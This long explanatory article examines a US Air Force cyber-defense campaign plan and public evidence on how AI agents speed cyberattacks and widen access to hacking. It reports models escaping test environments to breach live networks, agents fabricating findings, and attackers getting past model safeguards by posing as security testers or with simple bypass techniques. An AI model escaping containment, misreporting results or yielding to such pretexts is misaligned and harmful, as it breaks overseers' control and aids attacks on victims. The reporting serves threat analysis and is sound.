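# The Air Forces Cyber plan against AI-enabled cyberattacks

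## What Air Forces Cyber announced

The Air Forces Cyber defensive campaign plan is a US military plan to protect the computer networks of the Air Force and Space Force. It belongs to 16th Air Force (Air Forces Cyber), the US Air Force command that runs and defends the service's networks and supplies forces to US Cyber Command, the joint headquarters for American military operations in cyberspace. A campaign plan links many continuing activities to one goal and divides them into strands of work called lines of effort. Lt. Gen. Thomas Hensley, the commander of 16th Air Force, described this plan's four lines of effort in a speech on 26 August 2026. He also warned that AI is making cyberattacks faster and hacking skills easier to acquire.

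### The speech and its dates

Hensley was speaking in Montgomery, Alabama, at the Department of the Air Force's annual conference on information technology and cyberpower (DAFITC). Organizers expected more than 4,000 people over three days, according to Maxwell Air Force Base's *DAFITC 2026 to advance digital edge from enterprise to orbit* (2026). The event was closed to the public, but its audience included companies that build the AI that worried Hensley and companies that sell defenses against it. Organizers had planned for more than 200 vendor booths, and the speaker list included OpenAI's head of AI adoption for government and a senior executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

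Air Forces Cyber was worried about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and especially about AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Hensley said that such agents now do in minutes or seconds the preparation that used to take attackers months or years, and that frontier models make sophisticated hacking possible for non-state actors. He explained the first claim using the kill chain, a targeting sequence familiar to an Air Force audience: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA). He said frontier AI can run that whole sequence against a digital network without a person directing it. Gen. Adrian Spain, who heads Air Combat Command and is Hensley's superior, told the same conference that cyberspace will almost certainly be the first contested domain in any conflict.

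News of the speech came out in stages, which has confused its date. The trade publication Breaking Defense covered it within days, in *With AI hackers in mind, Air Forces Cyber develops defensive 'campaign plan'*, which remains the best record of how Hensley explained the plan aloud. The command's own account, Guzman's *16th Air Force Advances Cyber Defenses as Frontier AI Reshapes the Joint Kill Chain*, is dated 3 September in Air Combat Command's news listing. A day later, the trade site ExecutiveGov summarized that account in *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks* (Bennet, 2026). Readers who learn of the plan from either of the last two are likely to place it in September, though Bennet gives the August date of the speech. Guzman's (2026) caption to the official photograph puts the speech in August 2024, but the year is a misprint, since the image number on the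 same page begins with 260826. Hensley told the conference that the command had developed the plan, but nobody has said when the command finished it or who approved it.

### The command and its networks

The name "Air Forces Cyber" describes only part of what 16th Air Force does. Besides defending networks, the command, based in San Antonio, Texas, handles the Air Force's intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, its code-breaking and signals intelligence, and weather forecasting for the joint force. Its official fact sheet, *Sixteenth Air Force (Air Forces Cyber)*, lists about 45,000 people at 123 locations. That figure, which often appears near descriptions of the plan, counts everyone in the command, including weather forecasters and intelligence analysts. The command has not said how many of them defend networks.

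Hensley reports to two commands. Within the Air Force, his organization is part of Air Combat Command, one of the service's major commands. It is also the Air Force component of US Cyber Command, and in that role it plans and carries out offensive and defensive cyber operations for four of the joint combatant commands: Cyber, European, Space and Strategic. Air Force leaders had planned to separate Air Forces Cyber from 16th Air Force and make it a component of its own. Air & Space Forces Magazine described that move as still pending in an article about a reorganization of the Air Staff, and the command's September 2026 releases still use the two names for one organization.

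On the defensive side, Hensley is responsible for the Department of the Air Force Information Network, which also serves the Space Force and is part of the wider network of the Department of War (the US Department of Defense's name for itself since September 2025). He also decides whether the military's cyber weapon systems may connect to it. On a conference panel in September 2025, he listed the systems he is responsible for defending, and the Air & Space Forces Association (AFA) published the transcript as *The Expanding Cyber Threat* (2025). The first group is the desktop computers that airmen use every day, on unclassified and classified networks. The second group moves data for weapons and for command and control. It includes the F-35's logistics network, the links used for long-range targeting, global logistics, and the communications through which the United States controls its nuclear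 forces. The third group is operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as power, water and fuel systems.

These networks differ enormously in age and purpose, but intrusions into them have much in common. An attacker commonly looks for a vulnerability (a usable flaw in software or hardware) and then needs an exploit (code or a method for using that flaw). Attackers can also get in with stolen passwords. The first machine an intruder enters seldom holds anything of value, so the next step is lateral movement, which means moving from that machine to others in the same network. After that, the intruder steals, alters or destroys something, or waits.

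Each of those steps gives the defender a chance to stop the attack. The software's maker can issue a patch, an update that removes the vulnerability, and the network's owner can install it before anyone exploits the flaw. Sensors can detect unusual behavior, and a team can then remove the intruder. A well-divided network can confine an intruder to an unimportant machine.

### The four lines of effort

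Hensley's presentation and Guzman's written account list the same four lines, in the same order:

- Harden: airmen watch the networks around the clock, respond to signs of a break-in and go looking for intruders whom the sensors have missed.
- Deliberate defense: the command picks out the networks and infrastructure that matter most, nuclear command and control and global logistics among them, and gives them priority.
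- Proactive cost imposition: the defenders try to cost attackers time, access and freedom to move, and Hensley, though not Guzman's summary of this line, raised the possibility of attacking them in return.
- Defensive architecture design: the whole Air Force, at the urging of its chief information officer, moves toward zero trust, a security design that checks every request for access, including those from inside the network, and toward microsegmentation, the division of a network into small zones with controlled connections between them.

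Most of this is ordinary good practice, and Hensley himself called the first line the command's "bread and butter". He cannot deliver the fourth alone, because other Air Force offices buy and build much of what it requires.

### Where the plan came from

Hensley had discussed the plan publicly eleven months earlier and gave a different reason for it. On the panel of 22 September 2025, at the Air & Space Forces Association's conference at National Harbor, Maryland, he described two groups of defenders that had developed separately. Cybersecurity service providers (CSSPs) monitor networks around the clock and come under the 688th Cyberspace Wing. Cyber protection teams (CPTs) go to a particular network with specialized tools to find and remove intruders. They come under the 67th Cyberspace Wing, which also conducts cyber operations worldwide and provides training and test ranges, according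 to 16th Air Force's *67th Cyberspace Wing*.

The Air Force had treated the two groups' work as separate missions. Hensley thought this was a mistake, because both groups exist to secure and defend the same networks. He said the command was therefore writing a defensive campaign plan that "better synchronizes the nexus between our persistent monitoring and our point ..." *Air Force Looks To Better Synchronize Defensive Cyber Operations*, a report by AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, also described the plan as a way to bring the two groups' work closer together. Hensley added that the plan would need a strategy for placing sensors, because the command cannot put them everywhere, and a strategy for handling data, because the sensors will produce far more than people can read.

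A spokesperson for the command said in Breaking Defense's *To 'harmonize' better* (2025) that the push to coordinate the two groups came out of earlier work on "mission thread defense". This means following one mission from beginning to end and protecting everything it depends on, including hardware, software, data and the controllers that run machinery, no matter which system they belong to.

Hensley did not mention AI on that panel, and his examples of the threat were states. He cited the Russian attacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, Stuxnet (the malicious software that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges) and the attacks on Ukraine's power grid. He spent longest on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that, by his account, had kept access to American water, energy and transportation systems for five years without using it. By contrast, the intruder in his 2026 speech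 may not belong to any state and prepares an attack in minutes.

He was familiar with the subject despite the omission. In September 2024 he discussed AI with a Breaking Defense reporter for *Air Force cyber official says AI could help DAF...* (2024), but he described it as a way to help defenders, who could not hire enough people to watch every sensor. Charleen Laughlin, the Space Force's deputy chief for cyber and data, did raise the danger from the same stage in 2025. When asked which technology was most likely to disrupt American use of cyberspace, she named adversaries' irresponsible use of AI, including to automate exploits.

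Hensley overstated things in August 2026 when he told his audience that nobody had been talking about frontier AI models a year earlier, or even six months earlier. But if the remark roughly describes his own command's thinking, the command became concerned about these models no earlier than about February 2026, some five months after he had described the plan as under way. By that chronology, the command began the plan before it had the reason it now gives for it.

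How much the command changed in between is less clear. Three of the four lines match what Hensley said on the 2025 panel, where he talked about monitoring and hunting, nuclear communications and logistics as likely targets, and a zero trust architecture. Nothing he said there corresponds to the fourth, proactive cost imposition. The planners may have added it later with AI in mind, or it may equally have been there from the start and Hensley saw no reason to mention it in public.

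The plan may still suit the threat. Patching a vulnerability closes it to human attackers and AI agents alike, and barriers to lateral movement can hinder both. The plan's age matters more for its timing. It set out to get two groups of people working together, and may have assumed they would have hours or days to do so. Only the plan's text could show whether its planners have since revisited that assumption.

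Hensley said in August 2026 that the defensive framework followed an offensive cyber campaign plan, which his command had developed the year before. He did not describe the offensive plan. Since 16th Air Force carries out offensive operations for the four combatant commands, the plan presumably organizes that work, but no official has said so. It is also unknown whether the plan is connected to the third line of the defensive plan, where Hensley spoke of attacking the attackers.

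### What the command has not disclosed

The text of the defensive plan is not public. Outsiders have only accounts of a speech, from reporters and the command's public affairs office, and the remarks from 2025, when the plan was unfinished. Any more specific claim about the plan's contents is inference.

Secrecy about much of the plan is easy to understand. Lt. Gen. Kevin Kennedy, the retired officer who moderated the 2025 panel, opened it by saying that information about cyber threats is usually highly classified, and a ranked list of the networks the Air Force most fears losing would help an attacker. Other omissions have less to do with protecting the networks. Hensley and his command have given no budget for the plan, not even a total, and no public deadlines for any of its four lines. The closest available figure is the $9 billion that Hensley said in 2025 it would have cost "a couple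 of years ago" to replace hardware and software that their makers no longer support, but he was describing the two services' general backlog, not the cost of the plan.

The command also has not named a measure of success. Hensley said in Montgomery that the Air Force must field defenses that move as fast as the attacks do. Checking whether it has done so would require knowing how long defenders now take to notice and remove an intruder, and how long they aim to take. Neither number is public. Also not public are the share of the network that has moved to zero trust and how often the CSSPs and CPTs now work a case together, which was the point of the plan.

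The command's latest known release on its network defenses, which was out by 10 September 2026, fills none of these gaps. It comes from the same conference and concerns OT. *16th Air Force Accelerates OT Cyber Defense to Secure Warfighting Systems* (Guzman, 2026) describes new partnerships with national laboratories, a school for OT defenders, and practice on the Joint Electric Power Range, a cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks and defenses). It does not mention the campaign plan or its four lines, and it refers to AI only as a field in which industry and universities are helping. Its one quantified result is that 16th Air Force, working with US Cyber Command, wrote and introduced a new qualification standard for OT defenders in two months. Such standards have historically taken 18 months. The command has published no comparable figure for the campaign plan.

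## How AI shortens the steps of a cyberattack

Guzman quotes Hensley as saying that AI has cut the time attackers need for reconnaissance (studying the target) and exploit development from "months or years" to "minutes and seconds." Hensley did not say that a whole intrusion takes minutes. Guzman gives no example or measurement to support this claim or Hensley's other claim, that AI can run the whole kill chain unaided.

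### The kill chain applied to a network

The Air Force normally applies F2T2EA to physical targets. To destroy a mobile missile launcher, for example, crews find it, fix its exact position, track it as it moves, choose a weapon and get approval, fire, and then check the damage. The command has not published its own translation of these steps into the stages of an intrusion, but a reasonable one would be:

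| Step | Work in an intrusion | What AI speeds up | What can still hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Choosing an organization and listing the systems it exposes to the internet | Scanning many organizations at once | A person usually picks the target |
| Fix | Working out what software those systems run and where it is vulnerable | Reading scan results, testing suspected flaws | A usable flaw has to exist |
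| Track | Keeping that picture current as machines and passwords change | Repeated checks, detailed notes | Much of a network is invisible from outside |
| Target | Choosing a way in and preparing an exploit | Writing and repairing code | Human approval, false findings |
| Engage | Breaking in, lateral movement, theft or damage | Trying stolen passwords, searching stolen data | Internal barriers, alert defenders, the luck of finding a useful password |
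| Assess | Checking what worked and choosing the next move | Reading results and replanning | Someone has to verify what the AI reports |

The comparison between a missile strike and a cyberattack is weakest at the "engage" step. A missile's flight is short compared with the search for its target, whereas a hacker may do most of the work after breaking in. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, which has a commercial interest in the subject, divides an intrusion into seven stages, six of them after reconnaissance. The hacker also has to repeat the earlier steps inside the network to find and study each new machine. So even if Hensley is right about reconnaissance and exploit development, a good part of the intrusion remains to be done.

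### What the UK's tests measured

Much of the public measurement of AI hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. One of its measures is the time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human expert and still be completed by a model at a given success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May 2026, uses a success rate of 80%. The tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

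In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, which is about 2.8 for the earlier estimate and 5.9 for the later one. After a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would therefore grow to about 45 minutes at the earlier rate, or about an hour and a half at the later one.

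The faster estimate is fairly robust. Leaving out any single model moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and results from the research nonprofit METR imply 4.2 months for software engineering, a related skill. Two models released after February, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat the trend by so much that the test could barely measure them. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, the longest of which takes 12 hours. With so few long tasks, AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

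The growth in these numbers shows that agents can carry out longer stretches of work without help, which is relevant to Hensley's claim about autonomy. It is not evidence that attacks are getting faster, so it has little bearing on "minutes and seconds". A time horizon records how long a task would take a person, and a model with a 12-hour horizon might finish such a task in ten minutes or in two days.

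AISI's cyber ranges come closer to simulating a whole intrusion. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Human professionals need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Mythos Preview first completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. In the May results, a later checkpoint (saved version) of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. That checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

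Both networks were small, and the models started inside them, so the tests did not cover breaking in. Nobody was defending either network. The ranges also had no penalty for setting off alerts, as AISI noted, so the models did not need to avoid detection.

### The autumn 2026 results

The newest range is much harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers attacks by OpenAI models on the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for the models to find in its earlier ranges, but it did not do so in Zero Energy. Its only instruction to the models was to gain administrative control of the research division's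 Windows systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses about the network's defenses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

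Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, the network's software lacked recent patches, and one Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. This put them in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The machines were running automated protection, but no human or AI security team was there to respond. However, AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve on it.

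AISI has not yet published cyber range results with active defenders, though it said in May that it was working on adding them. The closest thing to a measurement is an outside test by the AI security company Irregular, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85%. The score for evading detection, which matters most when defenders are active, barely differed between the models, at 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol.

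Irregular also reported no successful attacks against fully hardened targets, which is hard to reconcile with the same model solving Zero Energy in every completed run. The two testers may define "hardened" differently, or the accidental head start may partly explain the difference. The definition matters because OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical", its top tier, if the model can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI believes its results support that rating for both Astra models.

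Another security company, Alias Robotics, argues in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* that cyber ranges without a live opponent severely underestimate risk, and it favors ranges where an attacking AI and a defending AI operate at the same time. However, ranges without a live opponent probably overestimate risk in some cases, because a live defender can stop an attack that would have succeeded on an undefended network.

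### Real intrusions and what their clocks covered

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed account of a real attack. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group, which it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored, using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations. The group persuaded the model to cooperate by posing as security testers, and got into a handful of the organizations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps: the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords for lateral movement, and the final choice of what to take.

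Anthropic's timings for two parts of the campaign are the best public evidence on individual stages. The agents worked for one to four hours to get from the first scan of a target to a foothold inside it, while the human operator worked for two to ten minutes. Stealing and sorting the contents of a database took the agents two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. The agents made several requests per second at their busiest, but each stage still required at least an hour of their work. Anthropic did not say how long the agents waited for approval, which could have made the elapsed time much longer.

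The agents also made up findings, such as passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check every result. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The agents ran in 2025 on models much less capable than those that solved Zero Energy, and the problem may have shrunk since.

Investigators have timed longer parts of later attacks, but they start timing at different points. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 8 September 2026, describes a suspected criminal who used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials (passwords and digital keys) in under six hours. The AI agents scanned for vulnerable systems and fixed their own technical problems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says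 attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker had already broken into an organization's cloud systems before assembling the agents, and the six hours do not include that break-in.

The Israeli security company Sygnia investigated an attack in which one person broke into a large company's Amazon cloud systems and extorted the company. The attack took 72 hours, when such work would normally have taken weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*. It began with an application open to the internet and used no previously unknown vulnerabilities. OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* quotes Sygnia as crediting AI with speeding up reconnaissance, tool writing and the adaptation of tools to the victim's systems.

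In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Unit 42, the investigations arm of Palo Alto Networks, described a ransomware intrusion that took less than ten hours. It estimated that human teams would have needed about two weeks. A person set the goals and made the important decisions, while AI agents carried them out and passed their findings to one another. The attacker also tried to plant hidden access in the victim's software, but an ordinary rule restricting changes to the code blocked the attempt.

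Only one of these investigations describes a takeover in minutes. OECD's *AI-Assisted Attack Breaches AWS Cloud in Under 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that on 28 November 2025, attackers went from first access to full administrative control of an Amazon cloud environment in under ten minutes. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig found the victim had left usable credentials exposed. Those credentials greatly helped the attackers move quickly.

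The comparisons with human attackers are less certain than the timings of the AI-enabled attacks. Investigators can reconstruct how long an intrusion took from the traces it left, but nobody ran the same attack without AI. The "weeks" a human would need is therefore a professional guess, made by companies that also sell protection against such attacks.

### Does AI run the whole chain alone?

People were still involved in the criminal and espionage cases. Morris notes in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that Google had not yet seen attackers use AI to exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are unknown to the software's maker, fully autonomously against live targets. According to Defense One's *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack*, attackers had by then used AI at every stage, but an executive of the security company Check Point said that attacks were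 not yet fully autonomous.

The strongest real-world support for Hensley comes from accidents. In July 2026 an AI model under test discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into the live network of another company, the AI platform Hugging Face. Booz Allen regards this as a model completing the kill chain by itself in the real world. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes several such escapes that summer, in which models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Hensley's claim that AI can do this was therefore sound when he made it in August, but these incidents don't show whether attackers were routinely letting it do so.

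In late September, Martin reported that no matching rise in attacks had accompanied the record number of software patches. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that by 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency blamed criminals' use of software that lets AI agents run security tests, and said the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), whose title names one of these programs, calls the resulting attacks "machine-speed intrusions".

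### How far "minutes and seconds" holds

A month contains about 43,000 minutes, so cutting a month's work to a minute means working 43,000 times as fast. Unit 42's figures imply a speedup of about 34 times in calendar time, and Sygnia's imply about seven times if "weeks" means three weeks. Both are large gains for an attacker, but they cover whole intrusions, while Hensley was talking about reconnaissance and exploit development.

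How quickly AI can develop an exploit depends on how much of the work is new. In a ransomware attack that Sysdig named JadePuffer, an AI agent fixed its existing exploit code in 31 seconds and continued the attack, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*. Turning a newly announced vulnerability into a working exploit takes hours, according to Check Point in Defense One. In the median Zero Energy run, GPT-6.2 Astra took most of a day to find an unknown way into a well-built network, though that time includes the rest of the attack.

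The evidence also shows agents speeding up only part of reconnaissance. Ordinary scanning software could quickly list a network's exposed systems long before agents existed. Agents can now read the results and decide what to try next in seconds. None of these cases or tests shows an agent learning in minutes how a closed military network works, which is the kind of reconnaissance that plausibly did take years. An agent cannot study a system it cannot reach, so someone may first have to obtain access through a stolen password, a careless supplier or a recruited insider.

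Hensley compares some of the slowest human work with some of the fastest machine work. The evidence supports "seconds" for single actions and code repairs, "minutes" for taking control of a system when the victim has left credentials exposed, and hours to days for a complete intrusion. Complete intrusions may get faster, however. GPT-6.2 Astra took little more than a third as long as its predecessor to get through the same network.

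## Who gains hacking ability from AI

Hensley also claimed that frontier AI makes sophisticated hacking "highly accessible to non-state actors", meaning criminals, activists and anyone else who does not work for a government. The quoted words are Guzman's paraphrase of the speech, but Gen. Spain made a similar point at the conference when he spoke of "reduced barriers to entry".

AI might let novices carry out attacks they could not before, bring attackers of middling skill close to the best, or help experts get more done. Only the first would make hacking more accessible in the ordinary sense of the word, but all three would matter to Air Forces Cyber. More novices would mean more attacks, most of them crude. Better mid-level attackers would increase the share of attacks that are skillful. If experts could do more, state groups such as Volt Typhoon, which already know how to get into American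 infrastructure, could go after more targets at once.

Hensley, an intelligence officer by background, knows how hard hacking is for a beginner. In the panel transcript published by AFA, he says he picked up a book on hacking because he was running a cyber organization, but got only to page 20 before switching to a different book.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides some of the best public data on what attackers ask of AI. The team studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It left out other accounts banned in that period because it didn't know enough about what their users had done to classify it. The team summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations.

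Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used it to develop malware, and 64.7% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised system to others on the same network. A lack of tools does not explain the difference, since 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, which can run commands itself.

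The team also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding together scores for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers, including some with little skill, were moving toward live operations inside networks, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

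Their most relevant finding for Hensley's claim is that an attacker's technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28, or about 8% of the variation). If AI mainly helped experts, the correlation should have been stronger. However, the score measures how worrying a case looks, and the team says it does not predict whether an attack would succeed. A novice who asks for dangerous malware can score highly without getting it to work.

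The sample also includes only accounts that Anthropic detected, so it probably underrepresents careful attackers, and it excludes people who use other companies' models. The figure for lateral movement may be low partly because Anthropic banned some users before they got into a network. The data don't show what these users could have done without Claude, so they can't distinguish novices who gained a new ability from experts who saved time. The study ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026.

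### The JadePuffer ransomware attack

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware attack run from start to finish by an AI model. Ransomware locks up a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. The AI agent entered a server through a publicly known vulnerability, searched it for passwords, and moved on to its real target, a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note, and then deleted whole databases. It used more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining why it was taking each step, which human attackers rarely write.

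Somebody started the agent, but it is unclear how much else that person did. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions. The agent logged in to the database server with an administrator's credentials. Sysdig never saw it steal them, so the operator may have supplied them.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thinks a person directed the ransomware agent and says this person "appears unskilled" (Scholes, 2026, *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*). The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. Walton also believes the operator forgot to provide a Bitcoin address. The address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, but it also belongs to a live wallet, and Clark could not tell whether the agent had made it up or the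 operator controlled it.

Of these cases, JadePuffer is the strongest evidence that novices are gaining hacking ability from AI. A person who apparently did not understand how ransomware makes money still destroyed a company's data. Clark concludes that someone without the skill to carry out a ransomware attack can now do it for the cost of running an agent. But Clark also says that none of the techniques was novel or sophisticated, and the target was a neglected server exposed to the internet, with weaknesses that had been public for years. So the case supports "accessible" in Hensley's claim much better than "sophisticated". The botched extortion is not very reassuring for a military network, because an attacker there may want only to do damage.

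### The Mexican government intrusions

The operator in Mexico was more capable. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, the attacker broke into at least nine public bodies and stole 195 million citizen records, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government Records* (2026). Investigators at the security company Gambit attributed the campaign to one person, though Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government...* refers to a small group.

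Some details of the Mexican government breach make it sound as if AI was in charge. Claude Code executed about 75% of the remote commands, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. A Gambit executive says in Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* that ChatGPT wrote thousands of reports for the operator on which internal systems to attack next and which credentials to use.

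But *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a "single capable operator" who directed every stage. Expert Insights likewise describes a mix of manual techniques and AI automation. The accounts are compatible, since a model can propose the plan and type most of the commands while a person decides whether to go ahead. The 75% figure counts commands, and one decision by the operator might have mattered more than hundreds of them.

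The operator appears to have been a mid-level attacker who did the work of a team. It is hard to say how much AI helped, because nobody knows how far the same person would have got without it. The models' safeguards caused some delay. Claude Code at first refused to help with reconnaissance, and the operator launched a live attack 40 minutes after that refusal, according to CSIS.

### Fast followers and open-weight models

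An attacker who uses an open-weight model may not even need those 40 minutes. Anyone can download such a model and run it themselves, so the developer cannot monitor its use, ban an account or withdraw it.

These models are the most natural test of another of Hensley's arguments. Breaking Defense reports that in his speech he called today's frontier models "first movers" and warned about the "fast followers" who can build on that work. He asked what more powerful tools these followers are developing, but did not say who they are. They could be rival AI developers, or attackers who adapt other people's models.

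AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measures how long rival developers' open-weight models take to match closed models at hacking. AISI gave both kinds of model the same 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also ran them on its cyber ranges. It then paired each open-weight model with the closed model it matched and counted the months between their releases. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On the ranges, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

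Two stronger open-weight models soon followed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In July, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack, in one of ten attempts, about three months after Anthropic announced the first model to complete it. But on average Kimi K3 reached only step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks that required turning known vulnerabilities into exploits, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average.

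Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. The research organization Epoch AI ranks it as the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, about level with the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated this estimate of the gap, the latest available, in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. It does not necessarily mean that the gap has widened since July. Mantell and Stewart appear to count back from October, which would include the roughly two months since GLM-5.3 came out, while AISI counts from one release to another. Epoch AI and AISI also use different tests.

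Open-weight developers are following the frontier quickly, but these tests give no evidence that they are building anything more powerful. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models. If the gap stays at 6 to 7 months, attackers could download something comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027. Whether it will is very uncertain, since AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight developers can repeat the jumps that closed models have made since April.

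However, a model that trails the best ones can still be useful to an attacker. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely impeded its tests of earlier open-weight models.

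Price also affects who gains hacking ability. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 an estimated $6.12. The difference was much larger for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, which cost $0.28 on tasks where Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. In CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026), Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW explains that cheap models sometimes overtake a frontier model because users can afford to run them for longer. Six months earlier this did not work, because open-weight models got lost on long tasks.

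Followers can also learn from defenders. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out what the fixes were for and built a working attack, using about $1,000 of computing. This is close to what Hensley meant by gleaning from the work of others, except that defenders did the work.

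### Doubts about who benefits

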